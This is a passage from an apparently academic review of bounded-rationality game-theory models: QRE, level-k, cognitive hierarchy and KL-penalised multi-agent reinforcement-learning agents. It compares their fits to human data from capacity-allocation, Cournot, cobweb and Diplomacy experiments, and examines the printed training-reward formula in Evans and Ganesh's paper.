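Logit errors can explain only so much here, however, because the formula never makes a less profitable order more common than a more profitable one. Even against a rival who picks a number from 1 to 100 at random, an order of 100 earns about 222 points on average and an order of 70 about 220. The gap is wider against rivals who avoid very low orders. A logit QRE with one λ for everyone can therefore spread its predictions widely, but it cannot make 70 more common than 100. The most common orders were between 60 and 80, so the model can beat its competitors and still put the peak in the wrong place. In the later experiment with uncertain demand, Chen and Zhao combined QRE with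 extra weights for how much retailers mind ordering too much or too little.

### A limited number of steps

Level-k models keep the equilibrium assumption that people optimise, but allow their beliefs about other players to be wrong. A level-0 player does not reason about others. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Players stop at different levels, and each player above level 0 assumes that everyone else stopped one level lower.

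In the capacity game, a natural level-0 order is the truthful one, 50. Level-1 and level-2 players then order 63 and 79, the first two best replies in the chain, and both orders fall in the range that most subjects chose. Level-k also explains why subjects ordered too little against the rivals they actually faced, which a model that assumes accurate beliefs cannot. For example, 70 is the best reply to a rival who orders 56, so a student who orders 70 has optimised correctly but underestimated how much the other students would order.

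The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong gives players more realistic beliefs. A level-2 player expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 players in their true proportions. In the common version, the levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the average number of steps, τ, is the only parameter. This changes little in the capacity game. A missing unit costs more than a surplus one, so a level-2 retailer still orders 78 or 79 if it expects at least three in ten rivals to be at level 1.

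*Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* derives predictions from this model and tests them in an experiment with paid participants. Orders should rise when capacity shrinks, when there are fewer retailers, and when the retailers are more sophisticated. Profits should first increase with a retailer's depth of reasoning and then decrease, because a retailer who reasons all the way to equilibrium orders 100, which is more than the best order against a typical rival. The experiment and the estimated model confirmed all of these predictions. Nash equilibrium predicts none of them, since it has every retailer order the maximum.

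A level-k model's predictions depend on what it assumes about level-0 players. Most level-k models assume that these players choose at random. In the capacity game, the best reply to a random order is above 90, so level-1 players would order above the range that subjects preferred. Honest ordering is a sensible starting point for someone who needs 50 units, but the modeller has to choose it.

The Cournot markets show the same sensitivity. If level-0 firms choose at random between 8 and 32, they produce 20 on average. With two firms, the best reply to 20 is 20, so every higher level plays the equilibrium. With three firms, level 1 expects its rivals to produce 40 in total and so produces 10, level 2 replies with 20, and level 3 produces 10 again. No level above 0 produces 15, which was the most common choice. A cognitive hierarchy model can predict 15 if level-0 and level-1 firms are equally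 common, because a level-2 firm then expects each rival to produce 15 on average and produces 15 itself.

Both models describe a single decision, while subjects in these markets played for many rounds. *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games* adds two kinds of learning. Level-0 players adjust to what has happened in the game so far ("adaptive learning"), and higher-level players revise their beliefs about how deeply their opponents reason ("sophisticated learning"). Only adaptive learning was statistically significant in existing data from a Cournot experiment, whereas both kinds were significant in the p-beauty contest, where players try to name a number close to a fraction of the group's average. This suggests that Cournot players follow recent outputs and put little effort into working out how deeply their rivals reason.

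### Players who differ in precision

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models assume that people differ in how far they reason, whereas standard QRE gives everyone the same precision, λ. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) relaxes the assumption of equal precision in two ways. In heterogeneous QRE, each player has their own precision, and everyone knows how precision varies in the population. In truncated QRE, players cannot imagine opponents above a certain precision, and that ceiling rises with their own. The paper treats precision as a skill, so less skilled players also have less accurate beliefs.

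The second version connects the two families of models. Suppose precision takes the values 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, and each player recognises only players below their own level. As γ grows, everyone above the bottom level comes close to a perfect best reply, and the predictions approach those of cognitive hierarchy. In Tullock contests, people spend money for a chance at a prize, and in experiments they overspend. *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2014) found that, conversely, logit QRE in these contests is a limiting case of a cognitive hierarchy whose members make logit errors, and that models with logit choice described the spending well.

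Rogers and colleagues tested their models on students at Caltech and UCLA, who played 17 small games once each, with a new random opponent every time. The models fitted about equally well in most games but differed in a few. In one of those few, both players chose A, B or C. For each choice, the table gives a player's payoff in cents against each choice of the opponent, the share of students who made it, and each model's best-fitting prediction of that share.

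| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Students | QRE | Cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 59 | 51 | 17% | 11% | 33% |
| B | 91 | 27 | 51 | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| C | 51 | 43 | 53 | 63% | 64% | 33% |

Both players choosing C is a Nash equilibrium. Step-by-step reasoning does not lead there, because the best reply to a random opponent is B, the best reply to B is A, and the best reply to A is B again. The best-fitting cognitive hierarchy therefore has τ = 0, with everyone choosing at random. QRE fits well at a λ of about 1 cent.

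Another game reversed the result. The row player chose Up or Down and the column player chose Left or Right, but the experimenters listed Down and Right twice each. In equilibrium the row player chooses Up 50% of the time and the column player chooses Left 20% of the time. The students chose Up 78% of the time and Left 71%. Cognitive hierarchy gave 73% and 50%, since Up and Left are the best replies to an opponent who picks at random from the three listed options. QRE gave only 51% and 33%. This is partly because the logit formula treats a duplicate as a separate option, so listing an action twice raises its predicted probability even though the game is the same.

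Over all the games, Rogers and colleagues found significant evidence that players differ, and in some games significant evidence that they underestimate one another.

Ignoring differences in precision between players distorts the estimates. *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* (Golman, 2011) shows that a population of logit players with different precisions does not behave like one logit player with an intermediate precision. *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* (Golman, 2011) shows that in games with two actions, a single fitted precision is always below the population's average, and that this bias grows with the gap between the payoffs.

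For example, suppose half the players have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 20, so their precisions are 2 and 0.05 and the average is 1.025. With payoffs of 10 and 8, the two groups choose the better action with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.52, or 0.75 overall. A single logit player would need a precision of 0.56 to match that, which is λ = 1.8. For the same players, the fitted λ is 1.2 if the payoffs differ by 1 instead of 2, and 6.9 if they differ by 10. A researcher who estimated one λ in the first game and used it in the third would predict almost no errors, although 19% of choices would be errors. Averaging the players' precisions makes them look more rational than the fitted model does, while averaging their processing costs, which gives λ = 10.25, makes them look less rational.

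### Comparing the models on games they have not seen

Each of the models above suits some games better than others. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared them on a much larger collection, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices from ten published datasets. They converted all payoffs to cents so that one λ could apply throughout.

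They tested five behavioural models: QRE, level-k with occasional random errors, Poisson cognitive hierarchy, noisy introspection and quantal level-k. In noisy introspection, players reason about one another's reasoning with more noise at each step. Quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, has levels 0, 1 and 2, like level-k, but its players make logit errors. It has five parameters, because each level has its own precision and level-2 players may be wrong about the precision of level 1.

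In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one subject chose, so the theory implied that the data were impossible. To include Nash equilibrium in their comparison, Wright and Leyton-Brown let players choose at random with some probability, which they estimated from the data. For games with several equilibria, they reported the best, worst and average results.

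Their cross-validation held out whole games rather than some of the choices in each game. They split the games into ten parts, tested on each part using parameters estimated from the other nine, and repeated the procedure ten times. The score was the likelihood of the held-out choices divided by their likelihood if everyone had chosen at random.

Quantal level-k performed best on the pooled data and was best or nearly best on most of the individual datasets. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy performed similarly. Both did better than QRE and noisy introspection on the pooled data, but the latter two did better on several individual datasets. Nash equilibrium with random errors did worse than every behavioural model on all but two datasets. Its estimated share of random choice was well over half, so most of its prediction did not come from equilibrium.

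Wright and Leyton-Brown then varied the assumptions of quantal level-k. The table shows some of the results on the pooled data. A score of 109 means that the held-out choices were 10¹⁰⁹ times as likely under the model as under random choice.

| Model | Parameters | Score (power of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | 1 | about 90 |
| Quantal level-k, original version | 5 | 108.7 |
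| Poisson cognitive hierarchy with logit errors | 2 | 110.5 |
| Best-scoring variant, with levels 0 to 3 | 7 | 113.5 |

These factors are large because they multiply over roughly 1,400 choices in each test part. For a single choice, the original quantal level-k gives the subject's action about 1.2 times the probability that random guessing does, or about 0.40 instead of 0.33 in a game with three actions. Adding logit errors to cognitive hierarchy raises the probability of the subject's action by about 3% per choice, while the two-parameter model and the original quantal level-k differ by only about 0.3%.

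Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the two-parameter model, which supports the view that a small correction is enough. Its parameters are a single λ of about 5 cents and an average of 1.12 reasoning steps. The best-scoring variant did slightly better on average, but its results varied much more between splits of the data. Fit to the training data also did not reliably predict performance on held-out games. One eight-parameter variant ranked fifth on the data used to estimate it and fourteenth on the held-out games.

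The models are simple, but their parameter estimates are hard to interpret. In the recommended model, a third of players are at level 0 and choose at random, whereas other studies usually assume that almost nobody does. In the original quantal level-k model, level-1 players have a λ of about 6 cents, but level-2 players believe it is 20 cents. This may mean that thinking two steps ahead makes people worse at predicting others. Wright and Leyton-Brown think the gap more likely stands in for level-2 players expecting some opponents to choose at random, as they do in a cognitive hierarchy. For the plain Poisson cognitive hierarchy, Camerer, Ho and Chong had suggested an average of 1.5 steps. The pooled data put the average between 0.70 and 0.76, which places nearly half of all players at level 0.

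The evidence also comes from games quite different from the three market experiments. Subjects played without repetition, against one opponent, and in 108 of the 142 games each player had only three actions. Wright and Leyton-Brown had to leave out an eleventh dataset, in which players had between 200 and 800 actions, because estimating the models meant repeatedly computing payoffs for up to 640,000 action combinations per game. The two-retailer capacity game, with at most 100 possible orders per retailer, has up to 10,000 combinations, which is manageable. The cobweb market would have a trillion, even if each of its six forecasters chose from only 100 possible prices.

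## Reinforcement-learning agents that pay a cost for reasoning

Reinforcement-learning agents try actions and see what they earn, so they mostly encounter the combinations of players' actions that come up in play. They don't have to work through every combination, which Wright and Leyton-Brown's method requires, and six simulated forecasters can learn even in the cobweb market. This is the main practical argument for using reinforcement learning to predict behaviour. Evans and Ganesh include a penalty for reasoning in the reward so that training does not end in perfect rationality.

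### The penalised reward

Evans and Ganesh start by limiting how far an agent's policy π may move from its prior q, using KL divergence as the measure of distance. They then replace the limit with a price. The agent may move as far as it likes, but it pays the processing cost λ for each unit of divergence. In a single decision where action a has expected payoff U(a), it maximises

Σ_a π(a)·U(a) − λ · Σ_a π(a) ln( π(a) / q(a) )

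In a game with several rounds, the penalty applies in every state the agent reaches. It is more convenient than the limit because it changes only the reward, so PPO or another standard algorithm can train the agent without modification. With the penalty, the modeller also does not have to decide whether a person stays close to the prior because of tiredness, habit or weak arithmetic.

To find the best policy, suppose the agent shifts a tiny amount of probability from action b to action a. Per unit shifted, its expected payoff changes by U(a) − U(b), and its penalty changes by λ times the difference between ln(π(a)/q(a)) and ln(π(b)/q(b)). At the best policy no shift is worthwhile, so these two changes are equal for every pair of actions. That means

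U(a) − λ ln( π(a) / q(a) ) = v

where v is the same number for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = q(a)·exp(U(a)/λ) / Σ_b q(b)·exp(U(b)/λ)

An action's probability is its prior probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its payoff, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the prior q is uniform, it cancels and leaves the logit formula. As λ falls to 0, the factor for the best action outgrows the others, so the probability of choosing that action approaches 1, unless its prior probability is zero. As λ grows without limit, all the factors approach 1 and the agent follows its prior.

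Suppose a firm in the two-firm Cournot market can produce 15, 18 or 20 units and its rival produces 20. The firm's prior makes the round numbers 15 and 20 each twice as likely as 18. The table gives the probability of each output at three processing costs, in cents.

| Output | Profit (cents) | Prior | λ = 0.2 | λ = 2 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15.00 | 40% | 1% | 29% | 39% |
| 18 | 15.84 | 20% | 18% | 22% | 20% |
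| 20 | 16.00 | 40% | 81% | 48% | 41% |

At λ = 2 the firm produces 15 more often than 18, although 18 earns more. With a uniform prior it would produce 18 more often, 36% of the time against 24% for 15. An uneven prior can therefore produce the separate peaks at 15 and 25 in Fouraker and Siegel's data, which the logit formula cannot.

The same freedom lets a modeller match any dataset perfectly without predicting anything, by setting the prior equal to the observed human frequencies and making λ very large. Evans and Ganesh guard against this by using uniform priors whenever they compare their agents with other models. They also built a version of the two-firm game with a prior that favours round numbers, but excluded it from the comparison because they thought of it after seeing the data.

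### Why the cost has to be there during training

Evans and Ganesh decided against the simpler method of training perfect agents and adding noise to their choices afterwards, because such agents never learn to respond to each other's mistakes. Their example is rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. If one player has a bias and always plays scissors, the best reply is to play rock every time. An agent trained only against an unbiased opponent never had a reason to prefer rock, and adding noise to its policy does not create that preference.

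Ignoring the rival's errors caused a smaller loss in the simplified capacity game, raising the probability of ordering 100 only from 0.70 to 0.73. In that game, ordering 100 earns more whichever order the rival places, whereas in rock-paper-scissors the best move depends entirely on the opponent.

Another option is to give every agent its own network and its own λ, and to train them all together. These agents learn about each other's limits, but the method needs more compute as the population grows. A simulation with 100 agents needs 100 networks, and the modeller has to estimate 100 values of λ that nobody can observe. With so many free parameters, the model may also fit noise in the calibration data. Even for a market with two firms, calibration requires many rounds of training, because it means trying many values of λ, and a network trained at one value does not carry over to another.

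### One network for a whole population

Evans and Ganesh's solution is the supertype, a group of agents that share one neural network and one reward function but each have their own λ. Ganesh had earlier worked with other colleagues on supertypes of rational traders in over-the-counter markets. The new step was to let members of a supertype differ in how well they reason.

During training, each agent's λ comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The network takes as input what the agent can see of the game, its identity number, its λ and its prior, and returns a probability for each action. Each agent earns its payoff minus a penalty scaled by its own λ, and PPO uses all the agents' experience to update the shared weights. Because the network trains on many values of λ, it learns how behaviour changes with λ and can then play a careful or a careless firm depending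 on the value it receives. The identity number lets agents behave differently despite sharing a network, which they may need to do when they compete.

The network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and trains for 500 iterations, the same as the standard MARL agents in the comparison. With 100 agents, the modeller has to calibrate two numbers, μ and σ. If σ is 0, every agent has the same processing cost, and if μ is 0 as well, they are fully rational.

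Evans and Ganesh draw λ from a normal distribution, which can produce negative values. A negative λ would reward an agent for moving away from its prior, so they set negative draws to 0 and never let σ exceed μ. When σ equals μ, about 16% of the draws are negative, and that share of agents is perfectly rational. A modeller who chooses a large σ to represent a variety of ordinary people therefore also gets a group of perfectly rational agents.

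Agents that share a network also tend to behave similarly when their values of λ are similar, because a small network's output changes gradually with its input. Evans and Ganesh see this smoothness as protection against overfitting, but it would be a drawback in a game where a slightly more careful player ought to act very differently.

### The link to quantal response equilibrium

Evans and Ganesh argue that their agents approximate a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) when they all have a uniform prior and the same λ. Under those conditions, once all the agents have stopped learning, each plays a logit response to the others' actual behaviour, as a logit QRE requires.

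In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a zero-sum game, both players choose their first action with probability 0.4 in the Nash equilibrium. In the QRE, the two players' probabilities are 0.489 and 0.391 at λ = 1, 0.418 and 0.387 at λ = 0.2, and 0.401 and 0.399 at λ = 0.01. Agents that train with a penalty settle at one of these points, so they can appear to have failed to find the Nash equilibrium when they have correctly found a QRE.

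Evans and Ganesh note that their network also ends in a softmax, but a softmax can express any policy that gives every action some probability. The policy is a logit response only if the network's score for each action equals U(a)/λ plus a constant that is the same for every action. Whether training produces such scores depends on the reward.

When λ varies between agents, Evans and Ganesh compare the outcome to a version of QRE in which players can have mistaken beliefs about each other. But training tends to correct such mistakes, because agents learn by playing the rest of the population, and one that misjudged its rivals would earn less and adjust. If real subjects underestimate their opponents, as Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer found in some games, agents that train until learning levels off probably won't reproduce that bias. They also do not reproduce the mistaken beliefs that let level-k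 models explain low orders in the capacity game.

### A check of the printed training reward

The argument above uses the full KL divergence. An agent in training takes one action at a time, so it needs a penalty for single actions. In the formula that Evans and Ganesh print and use throughout, an agent that takes action a pays

λ · π(a) ln( π(a) / q(a) )

They justify it by pointing out that these terms add up to the KL divergence over all actions. But the agent takes action a with probability π(a), so averaging over many rounds multiplies each term by π(a) again, and the average penalty is λ Σ_a π(a)² ln(π(a)/q(a)). For the average penalty to equal λ times the KL divergence, the penalty for each action taken should be λ ln(π(a)/q(a)).

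The rest of this check is this reference's own calculation of how much the extra π(a) matters. It applies to the formula as printed. A program that used only the logarithm as the penalty would not have this problem.

PPO treats the reward as a number that came back from the game and makes actions that earn more than average more likely, so learning comes to rest when every action still in use earns the same amount v after the penalty. If the agent pays the logarithm alone, this condition is the equation for the best policy derived earlier, and the agent rests at q(a)·exp(U(a)/λ), rescaled. Under the printed penalty the condition is

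U(a) − λ · π(a) ln( π(a) / q(a) ) = v

and solving it for the actions still in use gives

π(a) = q(a) · exp( W( (U(a) − v) / (λ·q(a)) ) )

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w·exp(w). This is not the logit formula, even when the prior is uniform. The table shows how often an agent with a uniform prior chooses the better of two actions that pay 10 and 8.

| λ | Logarithm alone | Printed penalty |
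|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 100% |
| 4 | 62% | 76% |
| 20 | 52% | 55% |

At λ = 2 the worse action disappears completely because the printed formula gives it too small a bonus when it is rare. When an agent takes an action less often than its prior suggests, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. With the logarithm alone, this bonus grows without limit as the action becomes rarer, so no action ever disappears. In the printed formula, the bonus is at most about 0.37·λ·q(a) and shrinks to zero as the action's probability approaches zero.

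The printed penalty also changes the scale of λ. For policies close to a uniform prior over n actions, it has the same effect as the logarithmic penalty with λ/n in place of λ. The same λ therefore restricts an agent much less when it chooses among the 100 possible orders in the capacity game than when it chooses between two actions.

In the two-firm Cournot market, with λ at 2 cents and a uniform prior, firms subject to the printed penalty always produce between 17 and 23 units, whereas logit firms make almost half of their choices outside that range.

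PPO does not account for how changing π changes the penalty. An algorithm that did would choose the better of the two actions 67% of the time at λ = 2, which still differs from the logit probability.

The argument for QRE therefore holds for agents penalised by the full KL divergence, or by the logarithm for each action, but not for agents penalised by the printed formula. All of them maximise their payoff at λ = 0 and follow their prior when λ is very large. In between, agents trained with the printed penalty follow a different rule, so their fitted λ should not be compared with estimates from QRE studies. The errors that Evans and Ganesh report on human data do not depend on this argument, because they come from comparing the trained agents' choices with the subjects' choices.

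### Paying for information

Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, also subtract a penalty from the reward, but the penalty is for attention. Economists call this rational inattention. Evans and Ganesh regard another 2022 paper by the same three researchers as the seminal work on realistic limits in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

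The cost is the mutual information between what an agent observes and what it does. An agent that sees o and takes action a pays

λ ln( π(a|o) / p(a) )

where π(a|o) is the probability of a after seeing o, and p(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. This is a logarithm without an extra π(a), so its average is a proper KL divergence. The agent's own average behaviour takes the place of the prior.

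Replacing KL divergence from a fixed prior with mutual information has a large effect in laboratory games, because an agent that acts the same way whatever it observes then receives no penalty. For a retailer who always orders 100, the mutual information is zero, but the KL divergence from a uniform prior over 100 possible orders is ln 100, or about 4.6. An agent penalized only for mutual information is therefore perfectly rational in a one-round game with nothing to observe. This penalty suits problems where the hard part is noticing something, but it cannot explain why students who have read all the rules still do not order 100.

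This cost is also harder to compute, because p(a) depends on what the agent does in every situation and changes during training. Mu and colleagues train a second network to distinguish real observation-action pairs from randomly shuffled ones, and estimate the cost from its output. A fixed prior makes this step unnecessary.

Mu and colleagues applied the method to a simulated manager who sets wages. In the simplest version, a manager penalized for attention used simpler wage schedules and made less profit, and the employees were better off. With several employees over several periods, inattention to output closed the wage gaps between more and less able employees, while inattention to effort led employees to work harder for essentially no extra pay. The researchers had no experimental data for these settings, so it is unclear whether human managers behave this way.

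### A prior learned from human games

A uniform prior treats every action as equally likely, which is rarely true of a game that people know well. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead learned the prior from people by training a network to imitate human moves. Their method, piKL, then plans moves with a penalty of λ for each unit of KL divergence from the network's policy.

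For games with simultaneous moves, the program simulates the current turn many times and updates each player's policy after every simulation. The updates lead to the same formula as before, the prior multiplied by exp(U/λ) and rescaled, without sampling the penalty. Jacob and colleagues show that with a uniform prior their algorithm converges towards a QRE, so the problem with the printed training reward does not affect the link to QRE here.

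Jacob and colleagues ran their largest test on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. Players reveal their orders at the same time and need allies to do well. The test used the version without conversation. They measured how often each program predicted the orders that people gave in 226 games, and its score in 700 games against six copies of the imitation network. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than planning without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. Two agents from earlier work, trained by reinforcement learning without the penalty, predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of the orders.

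The chess and Go experiments used a standard tree search, which has a similar penalty built in but with the two distributions in the KL divergence swapped. The table shows how often the program's first choice matched the human player's move, using the best of five penalty settings.

| Players | Imitation alone | Imitation with search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
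| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

Search improved predictions most for the strongest chess players, and the best penalty was weaker for them than for the others, as expected if λ measures skill. But almost all of the accuracy comes from imitation. Search added at most about one percentage point in chess and Go, and in Diplomacy it made the program stronger without clearly improving its predictions. Learning a prior by imitation also takes far more data than a laboratory experiment provides. Each chess network learned from roughly 10 million games, whereas Fouraker and Siegel's two-firm markets had 64 subjects.

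*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single λ with a distribution, which brings the method close to a supertype. Each player's type is a value of λ, and the other players know only how likely each type is. In planning, the program treated four values from 0.0001 to 0.1 as equally likely for every player. On all but the first turn, it made its own move with λ = 0.0001, because its opponents did not know its type. The aim was to build a strong player, so these values do not estimate how skill varies among people.

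They used this planning method inside reinforcement learning to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus, and entered both in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. Seven equal players would each score about 14%. An agent trained by playing itself, without human data, came 32nd with 13%. The margin of error for each version of Diplodocus was about 4 points, too wide to show that either was better than the best humans.

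The training runs are better evidence of how well the agents predict human play. Bakhtin and colleagues tracked how often each agent's most likely move matched a human move in about 630 games that were not used to train the imitation network. Agents trained without the penalty drifted away from human play, even one that started from an imitation of it. The version of Diplodocus with the stronger penalty greatly improved its score and kept its accuracy high. The penalty therefore has to stay in place during training, even for an agent that starts from human behaviour.

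### Agents that expect the worst of their opponents

People also tend to dislike uncertainty about what an opponent will do, which neither a processing cost nor a prior captures. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) adds this aversion to QRE. In a risk-averse QRE, each player imagines an adversary who can change the opponent's strategy to hurt them, but who is penalised for moving it away from the real one. A parameter τ controls the strength of this penalty, and a second parameter, ε, limits how sharply the player can concentrate on the best action, much as λ does.

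If KL divergence is the adversary's cost, and an action pays R(j) when the opponent chooses j with probability π₂(j), the player values the action at

−(1/τ) ln Σ_j π₂(j)·exp(−τ·R(j))

An action that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability is worth 5 on average. With τ = 0.1, the player values it at 3.8, and the imagined adversary raises the probability of getting nothing from 50% to 73%.

Mazumdar and colleagues compared this model with human play in 13 variants of matching pennies from earlier experiments. For each game they found parameter values that reproduced the players' average strategy to within 1%. This is weak evidence that the model predicts behaviour, because it has four parameters that can change from game to game, a τ and an ε for each player, while an average strategy is only two numbers when two players have two actions each.

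Mazumdar and colleagues used the fit to support a claim about computation. They prove that standard learning algorithms can find a risk-averse QRE if players are risk-averse and error-prone enough, whereas Nash equilibria can be extremely hard to compute. For two pairs of cost measures, one of which gives logit responses, the condition for two players is ε₁·ε₂·τ₁·τ₂ ≥ 1, whatever the payoffs. The parameter values that matched human play in the 13 games satisfied the conditions, so some of the equilibria that are easy to compute resemble human behaviour.

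Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, showed that the equilibrium is unique under a weaker condition, that the product exceeds 1/16. They also designed a training algorithm for games with many states and proved that it converges under further assumptions about the costs and how much players value the future. Evans and Ganesh have no such guarantee for PPO, so when their agents behave differently from human subjects, the cause could be either the model or the training run.

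In ten training runs on a simulated cooperation game, Zhang and Mazumdar's risk-averse agents learned similarly each time, while results for agents without risk aversion varied from run to run. Mild risk aversion made training more stable even in some settings that did not meet the condition in their proof. All of their tests used simulated players, and their evidence that the model resembles human behaviour is the earlier fit to the 13 matching-pennies games.

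## Calibrating the agents to the experiments, and the reported results

Training teaches agents to act given their processing costs, but it doesn't determine what those costs should be. Evans and Ganesh set them separately for each game by adjusting the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the costs until the simulated choices resemble the human ones.

### Setting the two parameters

They tried seven values of μ (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2.5, 5 and 10) and six values of the relative spread σ* (0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1), where the standard deviation is σ = μ·σ*. These make 42 combinations but only 37 different populations, because the standard deviation is zero whenever μ is zero, whatever the value of σ*.

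Each population needs its own training run because an agent's best policy depends on how careful the others are. Each run lasts 500 iterations, and every agent has a uniform prior. Training uses no human choices, so a modeller can train the 37 populations once and reuse them in every comparison with the data.

In each round of cross-validation, Evans and Ganesh pick the population with the lowest mean squared error on the calibration half. Its error on the other half is one of ten test errors. They do not say whether one subject's choices can fall into both halves. If they can, the test measures how well the model predicts more choices from the same students, which is easier than predicting the choices of new students.

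Evans and Ganesh used the same grid of μ values for every game, although the payoffs are on very different scales. A firm in the two-firm Cournot market earns 16 cents in equilibrium, a retailer can earn 250 points in a round, and a forecaster can earn 1300. A μ of 10 is more than half of the firm's 16 cents but less than 1% of the 1300 a forecaster can earn. If the retailers had trained on raw points, logit agents at the top of the grid would still order about 90 units on average, well above the 60 to 80 that most subjects chose. So the training payoffs were presumably on a smaller scale, but Evans and Ganesh describe no rescaling. Their fitted values of μ therefore cannot be read as points or cents, or compared between games.

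### The errors, and why standard MARL lands near equilibrium

The table gives the average root mean squared error on the test halves. A lower number is better.

| | Equilibrium | Standard MARL | Calibrated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain (capacity game) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Cournot, two firms | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Cournot, three firms | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Cobweb | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

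The calibrated agents had the lowest error in every game. The standard deviation across the ten tests was at most 0.005, so the way the data were split does not explain the differences. The errors cannot be compared between games because the number of possible actions differs.

Standard MARL agents are not penalised for processing information, so PPO pushes them toward whatever earns most against the other agents. In the capacity game, the best order is 1.25 times the rival's, up to the cap, so the retailers keep raising their orders. Even near the cap, ordering 100 instead of 99 against a rival at 100 earns about 1.1 points more, which is a clear learning signal. The agents reached the equilibrium, so their error is the same as the equilibrium's.

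The signal is much weaker in the Cournot market. With two firms at the equilibrium, producing 21 instead of 20 costs a firm 0.04 cents, while a one-unit change in the rival's output changes the firm's profit by 0.8 cents. PPO therefore gains little reward by removing the last bit of randomness from the policy. If an agent produces 20 about four times in five and a neighbouring output otherwise, its error is about 0.13. The small advantage of standard MARL over equilibrium thus probably comes from leftover training noise that happens to resemble the scatter in human choices.

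Three firms that each jump straight to their best reply alternate between producing 14 and 16 forever. PPO changes policies gradually, which removes the cycle. If all three firms start at 16 and each moves only a fifth of the way to its best reply each round, they go to 15.6, then 15.36, then 15.22, and settle at 15.

In the cobweb market, the learners predicted the human data slightly less accurately than the equilibrium did. They can forecast steadily, since forecasting the average of past prices is enough to bring the market close to equilibrium. But agents that forecast well remove the volatility that makes the human data hard to predict.

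### The capacity game: a very good fit that needs explaining

The largest improvement came in the capacity game, where the error fell from 0.33 to 0.02. An error of 0.33 is possible only if Evans and Ganesh grouped the orders into 18 bands or fewer, since averaging over 100 separate orders would have capped the error at 0.14. The calibrated agents closely match the share of orders in each band, but the error doesn't measure differences within a band.

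Evans and Ganesh attribute the fit to subjects' "varying strategic bounds". But processing costs with a uniform prior, like logit QRE, cannot put the peak between 60 and 80. This remains true with the penalty printed in their paper and with a mix of agents who have different costs. An order of 100 earns more than an order of 70 against any rival who orders more than about 62, and most subjects ordered more than that.

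With an error of 0.02, the fitted curve can hardly peak somewhere else, so something besides the cost probably helped determine where it peaks. One candidate is the "ordinal" network design that Evans and Ganesh take from Tang and Agrawal, which builds the order of the actions into the policy and encourages similar probabilities for neighbouring actions. Another is that the agents had not reached their final policy after 500 iterations. A modeller could easily test either by changing the design or the training time and seeing whether the peak moves.

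### The Cournot markets and the round-number prior

The calibrated agents reproduce the main peak at the equilibrium output and the wide scatter around it, which is why their errors are 0.04 and 0.03. They do not reproduce the smaller peaks at 15 and 25 with two firms and at 20 with three.

Evans and Ganesh attribute all three peaks to a preference for round numbers, but only the peak at 25 needs that explanation, since 15 and 20 are also the joint-profit and zero-price outputs. 15 is also the best reply to a rival who produces 30.

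Other evidence also fits the view that the peak at 15 reflects cooperation. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Fouraker and Siegel found slightly more collusion with two firms than with three. Cooperation would then produce a visible peak at 15 in the two-firm data, but little or no peak at 10, the joint-profit output for three firms. Evans and Ganesh mention no peak at 10, although a preference for round numbers might produce one there too.

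Comparing Fouraker and Siegel's two information conditions could help to separate the explanations. A habit of choosing round numbers should appear whether or not subjects can see their rivals' profits, whereas deliberate cooperation should be stronger when they can. Evans and Ganesh pooled the conditions, so their results cannot distinguish the two explanations.

In the two-firm game, they tried a round-number prior that favours 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and the agents' curve then has all the peaks in the data. They report no error for this version, which is not in the table because they added the prior after seeing the data. A stricter test would set the strength of the preference using the two-firm data and apply it to three firms without further adjustment. The agents should then produce the peak at 20 and smaller bumps at 10, 25 and 30.

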